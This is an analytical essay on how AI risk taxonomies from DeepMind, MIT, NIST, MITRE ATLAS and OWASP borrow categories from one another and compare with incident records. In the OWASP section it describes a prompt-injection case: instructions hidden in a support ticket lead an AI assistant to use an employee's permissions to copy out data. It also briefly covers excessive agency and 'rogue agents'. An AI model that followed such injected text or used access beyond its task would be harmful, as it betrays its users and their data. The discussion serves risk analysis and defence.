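A shared omission is useful evidence of copying only when most other lists include the missing item. In the MIT sample, 93% of documents leave out risks from interactions between AI agents, so two unrelated documents would both leave them out about 86% of the time. Only 37% leave out discrimination, so two unrelated documents would both omit it about 14% of the time. That is still too often for one shared omission to prove much, but several unusual omissions together would be hard to explain by chance.

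These methods work less well when authors combine several earlier lists, because each new list then has more than one source. Language models also make the methods less reliable, because a model can paraphrase a borrowed list until no distinctive wording is left, or give the same odd phrase to two teams that have never read each other's work.

### When copying passes on good evidence

A category copied from a common source can still be correct. If the first team did careful research, accurate copies repeat its findings, but they all count as one piece of research. A copy can count for more if the second team checks what it borrows. Goldman gives the example of an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague missed, and agrees only after answering them. This expert might have rejected a false claim, so the agreement is evidence despite the colleague's influence.

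The earlier example can include such checks. Suppose, again for illustration, that the four later teams all start from the first list, but keep a serious risk with probability 0.95 and a minor one with probability 0.5. Each decision to keep a risk multiplies the odds that it is serious by 1.9. The five lists together multiply those odds by about 35, compared with 135 for independent teams and 4 for teams that mostly copy.

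Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, because its formal proof relies on an assumption that Goldman is not entitled to make. A follower who never checks a claim can still provide evidence by being good at choosing whom to follow. For example, if experienced security engineers could borrow from ten lists and most choose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the list is good. It is weaker evidence if they chose the list because it was the most famous or because a customer required it.

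The value of a check also depends on what the team compares its list with. Slattery and colleagues found that most of the risks they had collected fitted the categories they had adapted from Google DeepMind. This is a useful check on whether the categories can hold what others have written, but not on whether those writers were right, because the risks came from other lists. Abercrombie and colleagues worked from a repository of incidents and issues, which is closer to an outside check, although press coverage affects what such a repository contains.

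### Five tests

No formula can give the exact weight that agreement among real lists deserves. Pilditch and colleagues show that standard Bayesian methods fail even when just two friends report to a third and the listener hears only from the third. To weigh that report, the listener would already have to know how well the third friend allowed for any overlap between the other two. Readers of a risk list that draws on several earlier lists are in the same position.

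The alternative is to look for several kinds of imperfect evidence. Five tests are useful for comparing AI risk lists:

| Test | What to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Whether the authors cite, adapt or map their list to an earlier one | Authors may not name their sources, or may add a citation only after finishing their own work |
| Wording | Whether the lists share unusual terms, an arbitrary order or surprising omissions | Language models can remove these signs or create them |
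| Shared people | Whether the same people wrote, advised on or voted on both lists | A person who works on two lists may bring good evidence to both |
| Fit with incidents | Whether the categories match the harms in incident records | Records miss many harms and cannot contain events that have not happened |
| Change with new evidence | Whether the authors add, drop or revise categories after new findings | They may be responding to a new law or to another list |

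The lists' origins, wording and contributors show whether they depend on one another. To see whether the facts have affected a list, we can compare it with incidents and check whether it changes with new evidence. We need both kinds of check because a team may borrow a category and then confirm it against hundreds of cases, while two teams that have never met may make the same unsupported guess.

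Timing helps with the last test. If several teams add a risk soon after a major incident or experiment, and describe it in different terms, they are probably responding to the event. If they add it only after an influential organisation does, and use that organisation's wording, they are more likely copying. Deletions matter as much as additions. A cascade should weaken when strong contrary evidence becomes public, so if a heading still stays on every list, the reason is probably law, habit or a very broad definition.

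## How security categories spread, and how they compare with recorded attacks

Security lists suit these tests because their origins are well documented and because OWASP compared one of them with thousands of recorded incidents in 2026. The lists developed mainly from academic research on attacks against machine learning and from a list of common website flaws.

### From laboratory attacks to MITRE ATLAS

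In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks by three questions. Does the attacker interfere with a model's training, or only with the finished model? Does the attacker want to get harmful inputs through, or to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable? Is the target one particular input or inputs in general? Each question has two answers, which gives eight types of attack. Like the division between accident and misuse, this scheme comes more from logic than from recorded cases.

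Later researchers named attacks by method, and four names became standard:

- evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it
- poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from
- extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers to many queries
- inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's behaviour what was in its training data

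The evidence for the four categories was uneven. By the early 2000s, spammers were misspelling words to get past filters, so evasion described something people were already doing for money. The evidence for extraction and inference came mainly from researchers' own experiments. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from prediction services run by Amazon and BigML. A year later, Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that they could often tell whether a particular record had been in the training data of models built with Google's and Amazon's services. Both teams showed that an attack could work on a commercial product, but not that criminals were using it.

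In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with eleven other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK has a column for each stage of an attack. Microsoft and MITRE filled the new matrix with techniques they had judged effective against working systems.

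MITRE developed the matrix into ATLAS, which it launched in 2021. Most of the original columns in ATLAS, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration, came straight from ATT&CK. Two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, were specific to machine learning. Copying the format was practical because security teams already knew how to read it.

ATLAS also has case studies, which it labels as incidents or exercises. In an exercise, researchers or a company's own testers attack a system to see whether a method works. Exercises are good evidence that a method is possible, but they don't show how often criminals use it, so a count of case studies meant to show which attacks are common should exclude them.

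NIST's taxonomy of attacks has close links to MITRE's work. Its first draft, in 2019, had five authors, four from MITRE. The full version, published in January 2024, divided attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It placed both extraction and inference under privacy, so these three headings cover the same ground as the four standard names. For generative models it added attacks the earlier research had not covered, including prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend.

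### What attackers did in practice

While these lists were taking shape, researchers also studied whether the listed attacks mattered to companies. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Staff at 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Poisoning worried interviewees most, and the researchers suggested that one reason might be the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to produce abusive messages in 2016. MITRE later made Tay an ATLAS case study, so the same event may have influenced both what practitioners feared and what ATLAS contained.

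Many academic attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect a model's output, to find the most effective change. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, presents case studies, including one from a commercial detector of phishing pages, suggesting that attackers mostly relied on simpler methods, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Altering a page this way still counts as evasion, so the category fits these attacks, but much of the research under that heading described methods that attackers did not need.

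In a paper published in 2023, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. They found that people's prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how threatening they found attacks. This matters for any list based on a vote, because voters who have studied the standard attack types may rate those types as more threatening. In a 2024 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and other colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with the way companies used AI. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they could usually get.

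Some of the same names appear at several points in this history:

| Name | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Blaine Nelson | Berkeley classification (2006) | Early papers on poisoning (2012) and evasion (2013) |
| Battista Biggio | The same papers on poisoning and evasion | Survey of 139 practitioners (2023) |
| Hyrum Anderson | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (2020) | *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), NIST taxonomy (2024) |
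| MITRE | NIST draft (2019) | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (2020), ATLAS (2021) |

Agreement between ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that two separate groups reached the same conclusion. Anderson worked on the matrix at Microsoft, then co-wrote one of the best-known criticisms of the research behind it, and then helped to write NIST's taxonomy. But a team that includes a critic of that research is more likely to have checked what it borrowed.

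### A draft from ChatGPT and a vote

The second line of descent began in the spring of 2023, when Steve Wilson, a software executive, was collecting research on the security of large language models (LLMs). As he recounts in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on the subject, he used ChatGPT to summarise the papers. He then gave it a few entries from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and asked it to draft a similar list for LLMs. Wilson sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who wrote the first web list in 2001. He did not tell Williams that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him to continue.

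Williams's approval is weak evidence that the risks were real. Wilson asked him whether the list looked new and worth pursuing, and Williams had created the format that ChatGPT imitated.

A much larger group then took over. OWASP describes a team of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active, from AI companies, security firms, cloud providers and universities. They spent a month proposing vulnerabilities, wrote up 43 threats, and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. They had no body of incidents to work from. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, Wilson has since said that the risks on the first list were purely theoretical.

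The closest published text to ChatGPT's draft is version 0.1 of the list, from May 2023, though it is unclear how much of that version came from ChatGPT. The table compares the ranking in version 0.1 with those in the three full editions, using the 2026 names for renamed entries.

| Entry | Version 0.1 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (first "data leakage") | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
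| Excessive agency | – | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | – | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (first "model denial of service") | – | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (first "overreliance") | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (first "system prompt leakage") | – | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | – | 2 | 5 | 10 |
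| Insecure plugin design | – | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | – | 10 | – | – |
| Inadequate sandboxing | 3 | – | – | – |
| Unauthorised code execution | 4 | – | – | – |
| Server-side request forgery | 5 | – | – | – |
| Inadequate AI alignment | 7 | – | – | – |
| Insufficient access controls | 8 | – | – | – |
| Improper error handling | 9 | – | – | – |

Only four of the ten headings in version 0.1 have a clear successor in the 2023 list, so the two lists share 4 of their 16 distinct headings (25%). Three of the dropped headings looked like ordinary web flaws: access controls, error handling and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact another system. Access control and request forgery were both entries in OWASP's 2021 list for websites. The team therefore removed much of what the draft had probably borrowed, although some of the ideas continued under other names.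 For example, code execution is a possible result of improper output handling.

The overlap then rose to 67% between the 2023 and 2025 editions, and to 100% between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight. OWASP had therefore chosen all the current categories before it gave incident data any weight.

The voters had some freedom in drawing the boundaries between entries. In the July 2024 vote for the second edition, two candidates concerned attacks that reveal an application's hidden instructions. OWASP (2024) reported the results in a newsletter whose editor suggested dividing this problem among three existing entries. The published list instead gave it its own entry, which the 2026 edition widened to include other hidden material, such as descriptions of the tools a model can use.

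Model theft, by contrast, lost its heading in 2025, but the 2026 entry on unbounded consumption includes attackers who clone a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is the academic category of extraction, now under a heading about excessive use of computing resources. Someone who compared only headings would wrongly conclude that OWASP had stopped covering model theft.

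### What the lists inherited

OWASP's LLM lists have ten entries because its web list did. The 2023 team wrote up 43 threats and published ten, so readers can't tell from the list whether a missing threat was narrowly cut or never proposed. OWASP's omissions are therefore weaker signs of independent research than omissions from a list with no fixed length.

Prompt injection is a sound category, but its name also brought a false assumption with it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a database treats text typed into a website as a command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Wilson told ReversingLabs that, when the LLM list began, people thought prompt injection was similar and that enough care would largely prevent it. They were wrong, because a language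 model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. The 2026 edition advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model.

OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. Its ten entries are:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
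- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

Five of these have close counterparts on the LLM list. Goal hijack resembles prompt injection, tool misuse resembles excessive agency, and memory poisoning resembles data poisoning. Supply chain is on both lists, and OWASP first called excessive trust in agents "overreliance". Three more resemble headings that the 2023 team dropped from version 0.1: code execution, access controls and AI alignment. AI alignment returned as "rogue agents", which is very close to "rogue AI" on the safety list by Hendrycks and colleagues. Only insecure communication and cascading failures have no obvious precedent in OWASP's LLM lists.

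The dropped headings may have returned because code execution and permissions matter much more once a model can act, in which case the draft identified these risks early. They may also have returned because they are general enough to suit almost any software. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) compares the agentic list with guidance that cybersecurity agencies in five countries published in May 2026, and finds the same themes, such as giving agents as few permissions as possible. OWASP's list had been public for five months by then, so the agencies could easily have read it.

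References between lists can make this family look larger than it is. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that links each of its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, names all nine. Three are from MITRE, two from NIST, three from OWASP itself, and one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, so a category that appears in all nine appears in the work of only four publishers.

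OWASP may have added these links after choosing its categories, but they make later borrowing easier. OWASP now also publishes a crosswalk that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to security and compliance frameworks (OWASP, *Resources Library*). A company that adopts one of the lists can use the crosswalk to find the corresponding entries in the others.

### The 2026 comparison with incidents

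For the August 2026 edition, OWASP checked its vote against recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and sorted them with automated classifiers. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of each entry's rank and the incidents for one-quarter.

According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split because the list is a consensus product and they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when belief and evidence were far apart.

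The vote and the data agreed on some entries and differed widely on others. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's account, helps to show what drove each change:

| Entry | Vote and incidents | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Close agreement | 2 | 2 |
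| Excessive agency | Close agreement | 6 | 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | Rose because of the vote | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the incidents | 9 | 7 |

Misinformation shows how the weights can decide a rank. Suppose, for illustration, that it came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents, and that OWASP simply averaged the two ranks:

(0.75 × 9) + (0.25 × 2) = 7.25

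Under this method, the incidents can change an entry's score by only a quarter of the gap between its two ranks. Even an entry that came last of ten in the vote and first in the incidents would improve its score by just 2.25. Misinformation would rank above an entry that came eighth in both, which would score 8, but below one that came seventh in both. With the vote alone, misinformation would be ninth. With equal weights, it would score 5.5 and rank above an entry that came sixth in both.

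The same arithmetic does not explain prompt injection's rank. It would rank eleventh at best on incidents alone, so its score would be at least (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 11) = 3.5. An entry that came second on both measures would score 2 and take first place. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have done so, yet it stayed second. OWASP must therefore have used something other than a simple average of ranks.

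It may have combined scores instead. If both measures run from 0 to 100, one point in the vote counts as much as three points in the incidents. Suppose prompt injection scored 95 in the vote and 10 in the incidents, for a total of 73.75, while information disclosure scored 70 and 80, for a total of 72.5. Prompt injection would stay first, but with a vote score of 90 it would come second. First place could then depend on the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote, which a published rank does not show.

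If prompt injection would miss the top ten on incidents alone, at least ten other categories had more recorded incidents. The published list has only nine other categories, so at least one category with more incidents than prompt injection did not get its own heading. The classifiers evidently sorted incidents into more than ten groups, and the incident data could have supported a new entry, but it carried a quarter of the weight and did not produce one.

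### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, since strong defenses can keep successful attacks rare even when the threat is serious, as vaults do for banks.

OWASP took the small number of prompt injection incidents as a sign of good defences, but it would also have taken a large number as support for ranking prompt injection first. Incident counts therefore can't count against the ranking. Researchers could test OWASP's explanation by measuring how many attempts companies block, or by comparing companies with strong and weak defences. If the explanation is right, companies with strong defences should block many attempts, and those with weak defences should suffer more successful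 attacks.

Wilson also told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now unavoidable, and that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, defences that try to stop injections from succeeding can't be the main reason for the low count. The main reason could be defences that limit the damage, since a successful attack on a model with no access to anything valuable may leave little to report.

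Labelling may also lower the count, because prompt injection is usually a way into a system, while reports tend to describe the resulting damage. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blogger's guide to the 2026 edition, describes a diagram in that edition that makes this distinction. The outer ring shows ways into a system, the middle ring shows weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre shows the final effects. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, but the diagram indicates that it can also be a way in.

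In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket. An employee's AI assistant reads the ticket and uses the employee's permissions to copy out data that the attacker could not reach directly. This is prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure all at once. If a classifier gives the case only one label, the other two categories each lose an incident, and a label based on the damage would always leave out prompt injection. The defence effect could also be present, but it would mean that attacks are failing, whereas the labelling problem would mean that they are succeeding and being recorded under other categories.

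### Why excessive agency rose

An AI system has excessive agency if it can do more than its task requires, because it has too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. OWASP moved this entry from sixth to third on its list because, it says, agents are where the damage is now occurring. Jeremy London, an engineering director at the security company Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began. By 2026, agents with memory, access to files and permission to carry out long tasks had become normal.

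The order of events supports this account. OWASP's newsletter reported in July 2024 that voters were giving agents more importance, two years before the project weighed any incidents. The text of the entry also changed little in 2026. The Japanese IT company NTT Data Intellilink, in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), takes this to mean that a foreseen risk was now appearing in the real world. The entry is the best example in the OWASP lists of a category that experts chose in advance and incidents later supported. Unbounded consumption rose further, by four places, but voters caused that rise.

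Some of the people involved have a commercial interest in the result. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. According to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*, Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition with him, is a director at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, one of Zenity's founders says that expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly" on excessive agency. Invicti says in one place that they agree most clearly on sensitive information disclosure, and in another that they do so on excessive agency. The incidents offer some protection against a biased vote, since a company can encourage its staff to vote but would find it much harder to create hundreds of incidents.

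Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the entry for a different reason. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. He disputes the remedy more than the record of incidents, since an agent with broad permissions could cause many incidents and still need some of those permissions to prevent others.

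### Whether the data favours familiar categories

People who report incidents have usually seen the lists, which could make the data match the lists. Vulnerability databases are especially prone to this. They are built to record flaws in particular products, and their entries usually take the type of flaw from an existing catalogue, so an analyst who finds something unusual is likely to choose the closest type.

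*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, maps each of its more than 7,000 entries to both OWASP lists, NIST's risk management framework and MITRE ATLAS. This makes the index easy to search, but counting entries by OWASP category can't reveal a category that OWASP is missing, because every entry is already assigned to an existing one.

OWASP's classifiers could have had a similar effect on its own data. A classifier that chooses from a fixed set of categories will put a new kind of attack under the closest heading or fail to place it. The project left out 1,075 incidents (14%) because they lacked detail. New kinds of attack may be more common among these incidents, since reporters tend to describe familiar attacks more fully.

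Prompt injection is the main evidence against a strong bias toward recording familiar attacks. It had been first on every edition of the list, and reporters knew it better than any other LLM attack, yet at least ten other categories had higher counts. Familiarity may still have had some influence, but labelling, defences or the real frequency of attacks must have outweighed it.

The choice of databases probably mattered more. Misinformation includes cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and a person or another program acts on it. These cases involve no attack and may involve no flaw that a software company could fix, so the maintainers of a vulnerability database would have little reason to record them. Most of them probably came from the database of AI harms. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have ranked near the bottom in the data as well, and the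 vote would have appeared more accurate.

Among the categories that ranked higher on the evidence than in the vote, false output had the largest gap. It is also the category least like a traditional security problem. Mend.io suggests that voters were used to thinking about attackers and underestimated failures that don't involve one. Governance lists, including NIST's, have treated false output as a major risk for years. Security specialists could have learned of the risk from those lists, but it rose on their own list only because of a different source of incidents.

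A fairer test of the OWASP headings would ask reviewers who had not seen the list to read a random sample of the 7,714 incidents, including those the classifiers could not place, and sort them into groups of their own. If their groups were close to the ten headings, that would be good evidence that the categories fit the attacks. If they kept forming a group that is not on the list, it might be the category that had more incidents than prompt injection.

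## How categories of social harm spread

Several of the best-known lists of social harm take their categories from one paper. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021) set out 21 risks in six areas. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

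### DeepMind's 21 risks

The authors marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether there was already evidence of it:

| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards (harm from true information, such as leaked personal data) | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 1 | 2 |
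| Automation, access and environmental harms | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

For *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues collected risks from research in fields such as AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and gender studies, and from news and civil society reports, then added others from their own experience. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), describes a different order, in which DeepMind researchers first held workshops to identify risks and then used the literature to look for gaps. In both accounts, people at one company used their judgement to choose the risks, with published research as a check.

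The paper also left out harms from training models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and dangers that depended on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence. It didn't cover systems that combine language with images, which would exclude the deepfake video in the Arup fraud. These limits were reasonable for a paper on the language models of 2021, but anyone who reused the categories for AI in general would have to fill the gaps.

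"Observed" usually meant that researchers had seen a model produce harmful output in a test. In one test, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. In another, medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it said yes. The evidence that models might lead users to act unethically was weaker still. GPT-3 had done only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of people's actions, but the test didn't measure whether anyone would follow its advice.

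A few observed risks had already harmed people. For example, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit. This incident is much stronger evidence for the category of privacy leaks than a laboratory test could be.

Anticipated risks were mostly inferred from related technologies. For example, language models were expected to make scams more effective by writing personal messages and keeping up a conversation with the victim. The evidence included an experiment in which a small model, trained on chat histories, predicted a person's replies with some accuracy. The prediction about scams could well have been wrong, so later cases can support it in a way they could not support a heading as broad as "malicious use".

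The 2022 paper moved disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed", citing a student's fake blog post written with GPT-3, a study in which readers could not tell synthetic news from real news, and research on the cost of disinformation. The 2021 paper had already cited all three, but the standard had changed. The 2021 paper reserved "observed" for risks that needed no further work to show they occurred in the real world, while the 2022 paper applied it to any risk "already evidenced" in language models. The 2022 paper also moved unequal access to the benefits of AI from "observed" to "anticipated".

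The 2022 paper still gives the total as 21, but it has 20 separate headings because the authors merged some risks and split another. A later author who repeats "21 risks" next to the 2022 headings has probably copied the number without counting the headings.

### From DeepMind to MIT

Slattery's MIT team used the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy to categorize the risks it had collected. The team chose it because it was comprehensive, had been revised over several publications, and was, along with its companion papers, among the most cited work in the team's review. Citations are a weak reason to trust a list, since researchers may cite a paper because others do. The other two reasons are better, but neither concerns whether the risks are real.

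The ancestry is clear even without the acknowledgement:

| DeepMind, 2021 | DeepMind, 2022 | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Information hazards | Information hazards | Privacy and security |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse |
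| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| – | – | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The six inherited domains are in DeepMind's order, one of 720 possible. Some narrower headings are almost word for word the same. DeepMind's "Facilitating fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation" became MIT's "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The MIT heading on privacy also keeps the slightly odd phrase "correctly inferring", which DeepMind used to separate true guesses about a person from false ones.

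The team revised the categories as it worked. One author sorted 100 risks into the DeepMind scheme and found that many of the risks that didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems or attacks on them. The team added a seventh domain for the failures and a security heading under privacy for the attacks. It also added headings for competition between developers and for weak governance. After another 100 risks, it added a heading for AI welfare. The same author then sorted the remaining 577, and the team put dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals under separate headings.

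MIT's other scheme, which sorts risks by cause, comes from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He asked how an AI system might become dangerous and gave eight paths, which combine two times with four causes:

| When the system becomes dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Through its environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Path A | Path C | Path E | Path G |
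| After deployment | Path B | Path D | Path F | Path H |

For example, a person who uses a language model to write fake political news is on path B. Slattery and colleagues chose this scheme partly because it was the fifth most cited document they found, with 116 citations. Their coders had trouble with "cause", which seemed to include both intent and timing. They replaced it with "actor", and later with "entity" after an expert objected that a tool can be involved in a harm without being an actor. The final scheme covers entity, intent and timing, each with two main answers and an "other" option.

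Only the division by time stayed nearly the same. Any event must happen before deployment, after it, or in both periods, so agreement on those headings would provide little evidence about AI even if the two schemes were unconnected.

### Counting agreement with an inherited frame

The MIT team measured how far 74 lists agree using categories that descend from one list, DeepMind's taxonomy, so the measurement is partly circular. A document that divides up harms as DeepMind did will fit the categories neatly, while one that divides them differently may lose distinctions its authors cared about. The sample also includes the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind taxonomy and a 2023 successor, but these make up only 4% of the documents, so the taxonomy's influence on the categories matters more than its share of the sample.

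The heading for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm shows how a boundary inherited from an earlier taxonomy can affect a later one. DeepMind's 2021 paper had one heading for help with writing code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". Malware and the software in an autonomous weapon are both code, so grouping them made sense. The 2022 paper narrowed the heading to cybersecurity, but the MIT team, which also consulted the 2021 descriptions, has one heading for cyberattacks and every kind of weapon, including biological weapons, which have no particular connection with writing code.

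Suppose one list includes malware and biological weapons, and another includes only malware. The MIT framework puts both risks in one subdomain, so the overlap would be 100%. If cyberattacks and weapons had separate subdomains, the overlap would be 50%. NIST, China's TC260, AIR 2024 and the International AI Safety Report all share only four subdomains, including this one, so part of their agreement may come from where DeepMind researchers set the category's boundaries in 2021.

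There is also good evidence that the frame did not simply reproduce DeepMind's views. DeepMind's taxonomy lacked a domain on the safety and failures of AI systems, yet this was the most common of the seven, appearing in 78% of documents. Few documents would have covered it if they had all been copied from DeepMind's taxonomy. The figure is somewhat inflated because the domain has six subdomains and a document needs to mention only one to count.

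Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework creates a "lens". To limit its effect, they sorted risks by the original authors' wording and tried not to guess their intent. This protects against some misreadings, but the coders still had to choose from the headings they had.

A better check would be to sort the same 1,725 entries with a taxonomy that has a different origin. One candidate is the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, which has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. Volunteers revised these after several of them classified the same incidents and compared their answers. If discrimination and privacy remained among the most common categories under both taxonomies, the result would depend much less on DeepMind's taxonomy. The test would not be fully independent, because Abercrombie and colleagues had also reviewed the DeepMind taxonomy.

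### NIST's twelve risks

NIST published a draft taxonomy of AI risk in 2021, before the rise of chatbots. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, it drew on the OECD's AI principles, the European Union's ethics guidelines and a 2020 US executive order. The draft sorted the technical and social qualities that make AI trustworthy. NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 instead lists things that can go wrong, and it resembles other documents more closely than it resembles the 2021 draft.

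*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, describes its generative AI profile as a response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required NIST to write a generative AI companion to its framework, but did not specify the profile's twelve categories. NIST developed the profile with a public working group that began in the summer of 2023 and grew to more than 2,500 members. It released a draft in April 2024 and took public comments before publishing the final version.

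The table compares the twelve risks with DeepMind's 2021 list. The matches are approximate, and "partial" means the two headings share a topic but differ on the harm.

| NIST risk | Closest DeepMind risk | Match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Code for cyberattacks and weapons | Partial |
| Confabulation | False or misleading information | Close |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Toxic language | Close |
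| Data privacy | Leaking or inferring private information | Close |
| Environmental impacts | Environmental harms from operating models | Close |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Close |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance on human-like systems | Close |
| Information integrity | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Close |
| Information security | Code for cyberattacks and weapons | Partial |
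| Intellectual property | Undermining creative economies | Partial |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | – | None |
| Value chain and component integration | – | None |

Seven of the twelve categories in NIST's profile have a close counterpart in DeepMind's list. The profile's bibliography includes DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 papers and a 2023 successor, so NIST certainly knew the list. In the privacy section, NIST warns that models may "leak, generate, or correctly infer sensitive information", which is very close to DeepMind's wording. Under the test of descent, NIST's list descends partly from DeepMind's, and the wording supports this for privacy in particular.

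The executive order accounts for some of the remaining risks. It emphasized chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it called for ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. These concerns appear in the first and eleventh rows of the table. NIST also credited the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, from which it partly derived an optional grouping of the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and effects on society.

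NIST changed some of what it may have borrowed. Its April draft put toxicity and bias under one heading, as DeepMind's first area does. The final version moved hateful content to the heading on dangerous and violent material and left bias with homogenization, meaning outputs that become too alike. NIST also chose the word "confabulation" over "hallucination", explaining that some commenters thought "hallucination" made software sound human. "Confabulation" has much the same problem, since it is a psychiatric term for false memories.

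The evidence is a mixture of old and new. The bibliography for the whole document includes the 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that extracted personal data from GPT-2, which DeepMind had also used. Both lists therefore rest their privacy entries partly on the same experiment. On other risks, NIST had more recent material:

- For information integrity, it described a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread widely in 2023 and briefly moved the stock market.
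- For abusive content, it pointed to training datasets that contained known images of child sexual abuse.
- For security, it discussed demonstrations of prompt injection, which DeepMind's paper had not covered.

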